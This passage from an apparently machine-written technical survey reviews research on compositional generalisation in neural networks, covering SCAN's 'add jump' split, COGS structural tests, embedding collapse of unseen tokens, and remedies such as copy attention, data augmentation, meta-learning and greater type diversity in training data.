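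That allowance is larger than necessary, which makes the condition too strict. In Lazić and colleagues' experiments, the state has 1,024 numbers, normalised so that *r*² is about 1,024, and λ is 0.001. Taken literally, the condition would require *p* to be below about one in a million. But the vector with the higher score on a given state also has the higher probability, so training pushes it away harder, which narrows the gap. As long as the updates are small, each one multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ, whatever *p* is.

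This may help explain a result that the lemma as stated doesn't cover. Lazić and colleagues trained Transformers with AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser than plain gradient descent. The unembeddings of unseen tokens became much more alike than those of seen tokens, even with λ set to zero, and a stronger penalty made the collapse worse. Normalising the final state also made a large difference, as the lemma's limit on the length of the state would suggest.

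#### Reasoning with unseen symbols

To see whether the collapse matters, Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer decoder-only Transformers on small logic problems. Each problem gives some rules ("if A then B"), some facts ("A") and a query ("B?"). The model has to write out its reasoning step by step and then answer yes or no. Each symbol was a single token, drawn from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600, and they kept another 100 tokens out of training. The tests replaced either the query symbol or every symbol in a problem with unseen tokens.

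The standard Transformer did well when all the symbols were familiar but failed when even one was new. In its written reasoning, it skipped the unseen token or replaced it with a familiar one, much as the networks on SCAN wrote WALK for JUMP. Most of its wrong answers were "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

Lazić and colleagues then combined several remedies. One was copy attention, an extra attention layer that takes the embeddings of the input tokens it attends to and adds them directly to the final state, which raises those tokens' output scores. The others kept the embeddings from collapsing by freezing them at their random starting values or resetting them to new random values every 100 steps.

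| Embeddings during training | Standard Transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with any unseen symbol | Handles one unseen symbol if training has enough symbols, but fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Generalises if training has enough symbols | Generalises |
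| Reset only for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises except with 150 training symbols |

The number of training symbols matters here much as the number of verbs does in SCAN. With copy attention and normally trained embeddings, the models trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all handled a single unseen symbol early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 still did so at the end.

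When all symbols were unseen, more variety didn't help the same models. Copy attention can send a token's embedding to the output, but this helps little if the embeddings of all the unseen tokens have collapsed to nearly the same vector. Freezing and resetting both solved the problem, which supports the idea that the collapse caused it.

As the bottom row of the table shows, the unembeddings collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the models with copy attention went on generalising. Lazić and colleagues suggest that these models attend sharply enough to tell the symbols apart by the small differences that remain. Collapse therefore makes the task harder but not always impossible. They also found, unexpectedly, that freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the logic symbols worked less well than doing it to all tokens, and they have no explanation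 for this.

Freezing embeddings isn't a practical remedy for general-purpose models. On ordinary web text, small Transformers had clearly higher error with frozen embeddings than with trainable ones, while copy attention helped slightly.

None of this applies directly to JUMP, which occurs in the training outputs and has no other isolated symbol to be confused with. Patel and colleagues' best Transformer also had little trouble with ten isolated verbs at once, although each verb and its symbol appeared only once in training. One appearance may be enough to keep the symbols distinct, at least when the network has many other verbs to learn from.

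#### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

The same collapse appears in models in practical use. Google's Gemma 3 language models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The developers left 99 of them unused so that others could give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these 99 tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens in the versions trained to follow instructions. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

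| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The effect is much weaker in the larger models, which also have longer embedding vectors.

Lazić and colleagues then trained the smallest model further on logic problems, using 80 symbols that were unused tokens, English adjectives or letters. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 with unused tokens. They present the collapse as a possible cause of this difference. Letters and adjectives have other advantages, though, since they were common in the model's earlier training text, and letters often serve as variable names.

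A model's tokeniser splits many new words into familiar pieces, so the model receives no unseen tokens. In a preliminary experiment, Lazić and colleagues built symbols from the 26 letters, so that every token was familiar and only the combinations were new. Models did well on new symbols of the lengths they had trained on, but accuracy fell when a symbol was even one letter longer. Models trained on symbols of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer ones short, and those trained on longer symbols had trouble distinguishing symbols that began with the same letters.

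## Learners that need less evidence

Adults can apply a function to a new word from even less evidence than the "add jump" training set provides. In *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning*, Lake describes an experiment he ran with Linzen and Baroni in 2019. Participants learned a tiny invented language and responded to its instructions with rows of coloured circles. "Dax", "lug", "wif" and "zup" each stand for one colour. "Fep" triples the colour before it, "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, and "blicket" gives the colour on its left, then the colour on its right, then the left colour again.

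Participants studied 14 instructions in stages and took a test after each stage. To learn "fep" they saw only "lug fep" and "dax fep", and then had to answer "zup fep", although they had seen "zup" only by itself. This is weaker evidence than "add jump" gives by the counts in Conditions 1 and 2B, because the function appears with two known arguments instead of three. 88% answered correctly. Accuracy averaged 84.3% over the three function words and 76.0% on longer instructions that combined them. These figures exclude people who failed the attention checks or the study phase; accuracy was 72.0% with everyone included. LSTMs trained on the same 14 instructions, about 700 times each, got at most 2.5% right.

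Many of the wrong answers fit what the researchers call a one-to-one bias, an expectation that each word stands for one circle. *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) notes that most adults also show mutual exclusivity in such tasks, matching an untaught word with the colour that has no name yet. The one-to-one bias leads people to wrong answers about "fep" but probably helps them with "zup", because someone who expects a word to keep the same colour wherever it appears already has much of what "add jump" requires. Several groups have built similar expectations into networks.

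### Separating a word's meaning from its place

In an ordinary network, any word in a command can affect any part of the output. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, assume instead that the other words in a command affect only where a word's action goes, never which action it is. Their network works like this:

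1. Each word gets a meaning vector, computed from that word alone.
2. An LSTM reads the command in both directions. Each word's order vector comes from the LSTM's states at the neighbouring words.
3. At each output step, the decoder uses the order vectors to decide how much attention to give each word.
4. The average of the meaning vectors, weighted by that attention, determines the action.

Because the order vector comes from the neighbouring words, "jump" in "jump twice" should look much like "walk" in "walk twice" when the decoder chooses where to attend. Over 25 runs on "add jump", the network's mean accuracy was 78.4% and its median was 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. When Russin and colleagues let a second LSTM process the meaning vectors, so that neighbouring words could influence them, mean accuracy fell to 42.3%.

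Lake reports that the same design scored only 28.9% on "around right". Akyürek and Andreas (2021) reran it in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* and got 28% on "around right" but only 57% on "add jump". They say the "add jump" score is lower than the one originally reported because the original paper discarded runs with zero test accuracy. Russin and colleagues instead describe the rule as dropping runs that never got above 10% on the training data.

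Li and colleagues also use two vectors per word, and they limit how much information each can carry by adding random noise to both during training and penalising long vectors. A distinction between two words survives the noise only if their vectors are far enough apart, which requires longer vectors, so the network tends to keep only the distinctions that lower its error. The order of the actions depends on whether a word is a verb, not on which verb it is, so the order vectors can lose the difference between "jump" and "walk".

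This network reached 98.8% accuracy on "add jump" and 83.2% on "around right". For "around right", Li and colleagues used different settings, and the spread between runs was 13 points. Accuracy on "add jump" fell to 29.5% without the noise and the penalty on the order vectors, and to 79.8% without those on the meaning vectors. It fell to 68.8% when the decoder received its own last action as input, as ordinary decoders do, presumably because the action reveals which verb the command contains. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) formally explains this network's success on "add jump", which earlier theoretical work had mostly not attempted.

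SCAN suits this approach unusually well because its words either name an action or arrange actions, never both. Li and colleagues therefore built a variant in which adjectives for size, colour and material come in any order but the output must list them in a fixed order, so each adjective supplies both a symbol and a class that determines its place. "Rubber" occurred in training only in "push small yellow rubber sphere", yet the network got every test item right, while an ordinary LSTM got 2.1%. In the translation test with "daxy", it matched the reference in five of eight sentences instead of one, and the other three outputs were also correct French but used a different word for "you". On SCAN commands longer than any in training, however, it scored 20.3%, about the same as ordinary networks.

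#### A dictionary inside the network

Akyürek and Andreas go further and store word meanings in a table *L*, where *L*(*v*, *w*) is the probability that input word *v* translates to output symbol *w*. At each step the probability of writing *w* is

*p*(*w*) = *g* · *p*_write(*w*) + (1 − *g*) · Σ_j α_j *L*(*x*_j, *w*).

Here *p*_write is the decoder's ordinary prediction, α_j is its attention to the *j*-th input word *x*_j, and *g*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the ordinary prediction. Suppose *p*_write gives JUMP a probability of zero after LTURN, as training on "add jump" encourages. If *g* is 0.1, attention to "jump" is 0.95 and the table pairs "jump" with JUMP, the network still writes JUMP with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The table thus lets the network write a symbol in composed positions even when training has lowered the decoder's own probability for it in all of them.

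Akyürek and Andreas fill in the table before training and then freeze it. Their simplest rule for filling it in is essentially the first step of prim2primX. An LSTM with this table scored 92% on "add jump" and 95% on "around right". Three more general methods, taken from machine translation, information theory and cognitive modelling, scored 79% to 95% on "add jump" but only 0% to 2% on "around right". These methods associate "around" with LTURN because "around" after a verb always comes with "left" in the "around right" training set, a gap that also misleads ordinary networks.

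The network doesn't learn a good table on its own. On COGS, an LSTM scored 51% without a table, 56% with one that started uniform and was updated during training, and 82% with one filled in beforehand. Akyürek and Andreas point out that the network can fit the COGS training set perfectly without a table, so training does little to make it learn one.

### Rules for swapping words

Another way to supply the missing evidence is to state outright that some words are interchangeable. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, do this through the network's architecture. Let *f* be the mapping from commands to actions, and let *g* be an operation that swaps "walk" with "jump" in a command and WALK with JUMP in an output. The mapping is equivariant if *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*) for every command *x*, so that swapping before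 translating gives the same result as swapping afterwards. Then

*f*(jump twice) = *f*(*g* · walk twice) = *g* · *f*(walk twice) = *g* · WALK WALK = JUMP JUMP.

The network computes a copy of its internal vectors for every permitted permutation of the verbs. Permuting the verbs in a command only reorders the copies, and the output layer turns that reordering into the matching permutation of the actions. The network scored about 99% on "add jump" and, with "left" and "right" as the interchangeable words, 92% on "around right". If the equation held exactly, the network wouldn't even need the bare command "jump" in its training data, since an example with "walk" would count equally for "jump". The drawback is that the designers must specify which words are interchangeable. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) developed the approach with a network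 whose alignment of output symbols with input words stays the same when interchangeable words are swapped.

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, finds the interchangeable pieces automatically and leaves the network alone. His procedure, GECA, creates extra training examples in three steps:

1. Cut a fragment out of a training example, from the command and the output together. Cutting "walk" and WALK from "walk left" leaves the template "_ left" with the output LTURN _.
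2. Treat two fragments as interchangeable if both occur in at least one identical context.
3. Wherever one of them occurs in training, create a new example with the other in its place.

On "add jump", the bare commands "walk", "look" and "run" give the template _ with the output _, and "jump" with JUMP fits it too, so "jump" is interchangeable with all three. GECA amounts to Condition 2B with "sufficiently large" set to one, since one known word in one shared context is enough. Andreas notes that those three one-word examples are the only evidence GECA uses for "jump". Without them, an ordinary network would fit its training data as well as before, but GECA would produce no new "jump" commands.

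An LSTM trained on the enlarged set scored 87% on "add jump" and 82% on "around right". Akyürek and Andreas later got 100% and 98% with the same method.

A threshold of one is too low for real language, and Andreas calls the principle "obviously wrong" as a claim about linguistics. In English, *record* can be a noun or a verb depending on stress, so GECA would treat many nouns and verbs as interchangeable. He argues that such mistakes matter only if they do more harm than the shortage of data did. Akyürek and Andreas tested GECA on a small English–Chinese translation task, using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The model scored 23.9 with GECA and 24.2 without it, while their dictionary raised the score to 25.5.

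### Practice on many small tasks

The learner can also acquire the right expectation through training. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks so that it learns how to solve new tasks of the same kind. Lake applied this to SCAN by randomly assigning "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" to the four actions in each task, so "jump" might mean LOOK in one task and RUN in the next. The network stored 20 commands and their outputs in a memory, then answered 20 further commands by looking up similar entries. It couldn't keep a fixed meaning for "jump" in its weights because the meaning changed between tasks.

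For the test, Lake froze the weights and put only four examples in the memory, each a bare verb with its usual action. The network got 99.95% of the "add jump" commands right, compared with 0.03% for the same network trained in the ordinary way without a memory. For "around right", he added two invented directions, shuffled the meanings of all four, and stored only "turn left" and "turn right" at test time. The network got 99.96% of these commands right. On commands longer than those in training, its accuracy was 16.64%.

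Task variety mattered here much as the number of verbs does in ordinary training. With four verbs, the network learned to use its memory only if an extra training term rewarded it for reproducing the stored examples, and it scored 5.43% without that term. With 20 invented verbs added, it scored 99.48% without the term. Lake attributes this to the large number of possible meanings, which prevents the network from reducing its training error much except by using the memory. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same 24 verbs, with "jump" shown only in isolation, scored 12.26%.

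Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, extended the idea to a changing stream of compositional tasks and compared the network with people. They present the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, although the method did not solve the structural types in COGS. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network applied rules to new combinations of colours and animals after meta-learning. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

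#### Mutual exclusivity

Meta-learning can also teach mutual exclusivity. In another of Lake's experiments, each task had four invented words for four colours but gave the meanings of only three. The network had to translate strings that also contained the fourth word. After training on 19 of the 24 possible assignments of words to colours, it translated every string correctly on the other five.

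Jiang and colleagues' mutual exclusivity penalty didn't help on "add jump", but on "around right" it raised the Transformer's score from 19.9% to 32.4% and the LSTM's from 10.3% to 26.8%. Combining it with invented words, however, lowered the Transformer's score from 84.5% to 62.4%. All these Transformer scores varied by 10 to 24 points between runs.

The assumption behind the penalty, that different commands have different outputs, isn't quite true of SCAN, because "walk twice" and "walk and walk" have the same output. The penalty also covers only half of what people do, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. People assign two new words to two different new meanings, and the penalty doesn't encourage that.

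### Is the answer built in?

Critics can say that these methods give the learner what "add jump" is supposed to test. Patel and colleagues make this point about GECA, which adds composed "jump" commands to the training data and so "breaks the systematicity of the setup". According to Andreas, GECA creates 5% of the test commands for "add jump". If he means the standard test set of 7,706 commands, then about 385 of the 395 examples GECA added would be test commands, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that many of the additions have nothing to do with the test.

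Andreas replies that GECA uses only the training set and has no information about which commands will be in the test. This is a good answer to the charge of leaking test data, and the LSTM did generalise from 5% of the test commands to most of the rest. But GECA, not the network, groups "jump" with "walk", which fits the network's score of about 6% on "dax".

Some of what the network learns does go beyond the added examples. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) replaces GECA's rule with a trained model that recombines examples. In one case it reports, the added data gave the wrong output for "walk twice after jump twice", but the network trained on those data produced the right one. The network also answered "run right after jump twice" correctly, though the added data didn't contain that command.

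The architectures' built-in assumptions may be specific to SCAN. Lake objects that the network of Russin and colleagues translates symbol by symbol, which may not suit many domains. Russin and colleagues reply that they used no hand-written features or extra supervision, and that the separation doesn't have to be strict. When they let the order vectors influence the action directly, accuracy was still 88.7%. Akyürek and Andreas point to their gains in translation, which were largest for sentences with an English word that appeared only once in training. Gordon and colleagues offer equivariance as a hypothesis about language in general, but someone still has to list the interchangeable words for their network. Russin and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Dessì and Baroni in which a plain convolutional network, with nothing added for this purpose, scored 69.2% on "add jump".

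The objection applies more strongly to Lake's first experiment, which excluded only the one assignment in which all four verbs have their usual meanings. In 5 of the remaining 23, "jump" still means JUMP, so training included composed commands such as "jump twice" with the correct output. The version with 20 invented verbs never paired "jump" with JUMP, and the network still scored 98.71%. However, both versions kept SCAN's function words fixed and gave the network plenty of practice in producing JUMP. Lake accepts that the method requires familiarity with every possible symbol during training, and so doesn't meet Marcus's challenge of extrapolating beyond the training data.

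Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, tested how much the method depended on practising with SCAN's own grammar. They trained Lake's network on tasks drawn from a wide range of invented grammars, in which the function words also changed, and then gave it examples from SCAN. It scored 0.51% on "add jump" and 0.03% on "around right", so most of its earlier success depended on having practised with SCAN's functions.

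Nye and colleagues' own system scored 100% on both splits after the same broad practice. It reads 100 training examples and proposes a complete set of rewrite rules, such as one that turns "*x* twice" into *x* *x*. A separate program checks the rules against the examples, and the system keeps proposing sets until one fits every example. If time runs out first, it draws another 100 examples. Without this search, it scored 3.5% on "add jump". The system has a broader built-in assumption, that some list of rules with variables produced the data, but a variable that accepts any single word already accepts "jump" as readily as "walk". Nye and colleagues also adjusted their range of grammars to include SCAN's, for instance by allowing words like "turn" that have no output of their own.

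The table compares accuracy on the ten test instructions in the language that Lake, Linzen and Baroni taught to people. Most of these methods weren't designed for this task.

| Learner | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People, as Akyürek and Andreas report | 81 |
| Ordinary LSTM, as Lake reports | at most 2.5 |
| Lake's meta-learner, trained by Nye and colleagues on invented grammars | 25 |
| LSTM with GECA, run by Akyürek and Andreas | 41 |
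| Separate channels of Russin and colleagues, run by Akyürek and Andreas | 57 |
| Separate channels with noise, Li and colleagues | 76 |
| LSTM with a dictionary, Akyürek and Andreas | 79 |
| Rule search, Nye and colleagues | 98.75 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their network beat people on eight of the ten instructions, by 95.0% to 82.8%. But it averaged 7.6 correct answers on those eight and the same number on all ten (76%), so it must have missed the other two in every run. Those two require generalisation beyond putting a new word into a known place. The dictionary network also did worst on two instructions that were longer than any in training.

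## Phrases as new arguments

In the tests so far, the new argument has nearly always been a single word. COGS also tests a new kind of phrase. In one of its structural types, prepositional phrases modify objects in training and subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The correct output includes the term cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4), which means that the cake (x_1) is on the table (x_4).

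The subject position works like a function, since whatever fills it enters the formula in a fixed way. Whether training meets the conditions of Jiang and colleagues depends on what counts as a different argument. If every string counts, hundreds of noun phrases occur both as subjects and as objects, so Conditions 1 and 2B look very well met. If only kinds of noun phrase count, the evidence is much thinner:

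| Position | Noun with "a" or "the" | Name | Noun with a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | yes | yes | test |
| Object | yes | yes | yes |

By this count, only two kinds of argument appear as subjects in training, one fewer than the three verbs that appear with "twice" in the "add jump" training set.

### Over 90% on words, zero on phrases

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) gathered the COGS results of nine published models, four of which started from pretrained weights. All nine scored 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects, while their average scores on the lexical types ranged from 53% to 99%.

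All eight versions of Jiang and colleagues' Transformer scored 0.00% on this type. The version with the mutual exclusivity penalty scored between 90% and 99.7% on the three groups of lexical types. Copying the known words, which had helped a lot on "add jump", raised accuracy on nouns and verbs in new roles from 83% to 88% but left modified phrases at zero. The copying procedure works from a list of single words, so it adds no new kinds of phrase. Jiang and colleagues left open how to discover interchangeable phrases automatically.

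Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning network shows the same pattern. It scored above 99% on the lexical types and 0% on the structural ones, according to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025).

### What a Transformer can represent

Kim and Linzen concluded that combining structures is harder than handling new words for both Transformers and LSTMs. Yao and Koller reached a similar conclusion in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) after comparing sequence-to-sequence models with parsers that build sentence structure explicitly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* argues that the structural cases need an architecture that accounts for complex sentence structure.

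Some results fit this view. SLOG, a 2023 dataset that extends COGS with many more structural tests, also includes prepositional phrases in subjects. A plain Transformer scored 0.0% on them, while AM-Parser scored 57.6%. In AM-Parser, a neural network gives each word a type and hand-written rules combine the types. Bruns cites a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues in which deeper Transformers, with up to 32 layers, still scored near zero on this COGS type.

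But a Transformer can represent a solution. Bruns wrote one by hand in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into a Transformer's weights. The program works like this:

1. It tags each word with its possible parts of speech.
2. It compares the whole sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and another noun phrase.
3. When it looks for the noun that fills a role such as agent or theme, it skips any noun that follows a preposition.
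4. It writes the next symbol of the formula and repeats until the formula is complete.

Bruns's program scored 92.2% on the test sentences with modified subjects and 100% on the other 20 types, including the deeply nested ones. Bruns used a version of COGS with the same sentences but somewhat simpler formulas. The program never builds a tree, so its success is evidence against the claim that these cases need a parser that does. The results don't show that training would find the same rules, since Bruns supplied the word classes and the patterns.

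Trained Transformers seem not to learn the third rule. On the same version of the task, they averaged 19.7% on modified subjects over 20 runs. Bruns looked at outputs that had exactly one mistake and came from sentences with one verb and the agent to its left. In 765 of 767 cases the mistake was in the agent, and in 740 of those the network had chosen the noun closest to the verb. In "A cat on a mat ate the cake", this error would make the mat the eater. Networks with three or four layers did no better than those with two.

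Bruns predicted from this that a prepositional phrase on a recipient would cause the same trouble, as in "Emma gave a girl on a chair the cake". The networks averaged 13% on such sentences. Adding them to the training set barely changed the score on modified subjects, which was then 22%. So training on modified phrases in a second position didn't enable the networks to handle them in a third, although both training positions come after the verb.

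A network that does build structure can fail too. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* learns from worked-out parses in which each grammatical type also includes a direction. A transitive verb, for example, takes its object from the right and its subject from the left. In training, modified noun phrases only joined the verb from the right. The parser scored 0% on modified subjects in both COGS and SLOG. It scored 100% on everything else in COGS, and 100% on modified recipients in SLOG because these also stand to the right of the verb.

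AM-Parser's hand-written rules ignore direction, so they treat a noun phrase the same way on either side of the verb. This probably explains most of AM-Parser's advantage on subjects. An equivariant network similarly treats "jump" and "walk" as interchangeable. Using an explicit parse doesn't by itself make a model treat noun phrases the same way in both positions.

### Whether the training data settle the answer

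It may be reasonable for the networks not to generalise. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalisation it tests. They made this precise with a simple learner that stores every pairing of a function with an argument in a lookup table. Training is fair if it completes the table.

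Moisio and colleagues apply this definition to COGS. All simple noun phrases have the same form of output, so a test can fairly put a new noun in the subject position. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a different form of output, and training never pairs that form with the subject position, so testing it there is unfair by this definition.

Wu and colleagues partly agree. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, and learners presumably discover some of these differences from what they never hear. A learner that has seen prepositional phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that they occur only there. Wu and colleagues still think it is reasonable to ask whether a model can learn the more general rule. Jabbar and colleagues hold that the test isn't well posed. They found that it becomes easy when some of the test sentences are in the training set, and that it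 is also easy for pretrained language models, which have already seen subjects containing prepositional phrases.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the test is hard. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define fairness ambiguously, calling their condition sufficient in one place and a minimal requirement in another. A complete table is clearly sufficient. If it were also necessary, nobody could fairly test a model on a new structure, yet people understand new structures all the time. Their example is a sentence about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and fell asleep in its burrow, with a subject 32 words long. Readers can follow it even though they have probably never seen that exact structure as a subject.

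But that reader has met many other complex subjects, so the comparison with COGS isn't exact. Kim and Linzen counted prepositional phrases in a collection of speech to children and found 13 on the subjects of declarative sentences and more than 100 on objects. Children therefore get some of the evidence that COGS withholds. Kim and Linzen add that children probably don't hear these phrases in every possible position, such as on the subject of a clause embedded two levels deep. Understanding them there would still take structural generalisation.

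The definition is a poor guide to what networks do, whatever its merits as a standard. "Add jump" seems to meet it, since "jump" alone produces a single action just as "walk" does, but networks failed that test almost completely. Geiger and colleagues also found that standard networks failed on artificial datasets they had proved to be fair.

### Word positions in the output

Wu and colleagues blame much of the failure on the way COGS writes its formulas. Variables are numbered by word position, and the terms of the formula follow the order of the sentence. In training, the term for a prepositional phrase therefore always comes late and has fairly high numbers, as in cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6) for "Emma ate the cake on the table". In the test, such a term must come at the start of the main part of the formula and contain x_1. Wu and colleagues' ordinary models never put it there.

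These numbers don't affect meaning, since renaming a variable throughout a formula leaves its meaning unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the training data in several ways to loosen the link between prepositional phrases and late positions. In one version, they moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences with a prepositional phrase, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". In another, they also inserted "um" at random places. They also added participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects. These phrases had their own symbol in the formula, acl, in one version and shared the symbol nmod with prepositional phrases in the other.

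| Training set | Transformer (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| Some objects moved to the front, with "um" | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Participial phrases with their own symbol | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| Participial phrases with the symbol of prepositional phrases | 82.7 | 88.7 |

The format matters even more for the two other structural types. Training sentences nest clauses or prepositional phrases up to two deep, while test sentences nest them 3 to 12 deep. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so they include variable numbers that never appeared in training and whose vectors are still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, without adding any deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such examples, both networks handled the deeper sentences far better than any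 earlier published model. Length and unfamiliar symbols evidently caused most of the failure on these two types.

Formatting also affects single words. In COGS, each variable consists of three symbols, "x", "_" and a number. Removing "x" and "_" raised the Transformer's accuracy on "Paula" as an object from 62.4% to 81.1%. In training, a comma came before "x" 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. This is probably why the original format lowered accuracy, since after a comma the decoder is much more likely to produce a variable than a name.

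In 2022 Qiu and colleagues proposed formulas without variables, on which models score much better. Wu and colleagues object that these formulas lose part of the meaning. The formula for "A zebra needs to walk" mentions "zebra" twice with nothing to link the two, so it could equally describe one zebra that needs another to walk.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, ReCOGS, keeps variables but numbers them at random, and its scoring accepts any consistent renaming and any order of terms. On modified subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Both scores are above zero but still far below those on the lexical types. The better format evidently removes an obstacle, but the task remains hard.

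### Participial phrases in subjects only

Moisio and colleagues doubted that participial phrases helped because they changed positions and word order. When participial and prepositional phrases share a symbol, the formulas for "a man painting a spaceship" and "a man beside a spaceship" have exactly the same form, so the network can treat "painting" as another preposition. This "preposition" already appears in subjects during training, so the test only requires the network to use the familiar words "in", "on" and "beside" the same way, which is lexical generalisation.

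As a control for the version with a separate symbol, Moisio and colleagues removed participial phrases from objects. If these phrases help because they put modifier terms early in the formula, having them in subjects, where the test requires them, should be enough.

| Participial phrases in training | Own symbol (%) | Same symbol as prepositional phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In subjects and objects | 32.0 ± 17.6 | 83.8 ± 1.5 |
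| In subjects only | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 81.8 ± 4.0 |

The change made almost no difference with a shared symbol, but with a separate symbol accuracy fell back to about zero, even though the phrases were still in the position used in the test. Moisio and colleagues explain that when participial phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, little in the training data leads the network to treat the two as the same kind of phrase.

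This control varies Condition 1 without varying Condition 2B, which no experiment on "add jump" has done for words. Participial phrases in subjects give the function another kind of argument, which strengthens Condition 1. They strengthen Condition 2B only when they also occur in objects, where they share a position with prepositional phrases. Strengthening Condition 1 alone brought no gain, but the number of kinds of argument rose only from two to three, so the control doesn't rule out an effect from a much larger number.

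This also bears on the errors that Bruns found. In "A dog eating a bone saw a cat", the noun right before the verb isn't the subject, so sentences like this contradict a rule of choosing the nearest noun as the subject. The network still failed on prepositional phrases, so it hadn't learned to skip intervening nouns in general.

### From 2% to 92%

Moisio and colleagues propose that the real difference between words and phrases in COGS is how many kinds of each the training set contains, which they call type diversity. In the grammar they use, each way of building a noun phrase counts once, whichever words fill it, so "a cat" and "the mouse" count as one way and "a cat on a mat" as another. A new verb counts as a new way of building a verb, so the experiments that added verbs to SCAN also increased type diversity. Word classes in COGS range from 20 members (verbs such as "say" that take a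 clause) to about 400 (nouns), while noun phrases come in only three kinds, one of which appears only as an object.

To test the idea, they regenerated COGS with a computer grammar of English and added more kinds of noun phrase step by step. Each row below includes the additions above it. The test stayed the same, and no training sentence had a prepositional phrase in its subject. The figures are averages over 12 runs, and the scoring ignores the order of terms.

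| Training set | Accuracy on modified subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, prepositional phrases in objects | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| + adjectives ("a big dog") | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| + plural nouns | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| + other verb tenses | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
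| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

Each addition makes the training set larger, so the first row controls for size. Moisio and colleagues replaced words with others of the same class to enlarge the original set by 60%, matching the largest of the other sets. "Mary saw a cat on a mat" might become "Emma painted a cup on a table". Accuracy was 2.1% without the extra sentences and 1.7% with them, so adding many more noun phrases of the same kinds did not help.

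The verb tenses are a second control. They make the data more varied without adding a new kind of noun phrase, so the hypothesis predicts no gain from them. The four-point increase is less than half the spread between runs.

In the artificial phrases, made-up words link two nouns, as in "the dog a2 a deck". Moisio and colleagues added them to see whether accuracy would level off at about 70%, and it didn't. All these training sets are unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition, but the networks mostly passed the test after training on the last one.

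The order of the additions was fixed, so the table can't show what relative clauses would do on their own. The spreads are also wide. The gain from plurals, for example, is smaller than the spread around the row before it. But the rise across the whole table is much larger than any of the spreads.

It is harder to tell whether the number of kinds matters, or their similarity to the one in the test. The formulas for "the dog a2 a deck" and "the dog on a deck" both link a dog and a deck with a single term, and differ only in the name of that term. A network could benefit from that similarity as well as from having more kinds. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald, in which language models learned unusual phrases such as "a beautiful five days" partly from related ones such as "the beautiful five days". They think similarity was probably the more important factor there.

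### Verbs, patterns and longer commands in SCAN

In SCAN it is easier to vary the number of words and the number of structures independently. Moisio and colleagues created 120 training sets that differ in how many items they have at each of three levels:

- Verbs, where the test item is "jump", which training shows only on its own.
- Patterns that combine a verb with a direction, where the test item is "opposite", shown only in "walk opposite right". The added patterns have invented names, so that "walk avaa left", for example, gives LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
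- Longer commands in which one word rearranges three phrases. The test item is a word that puts them in the order second, third, first, and training shows it in one simple command.

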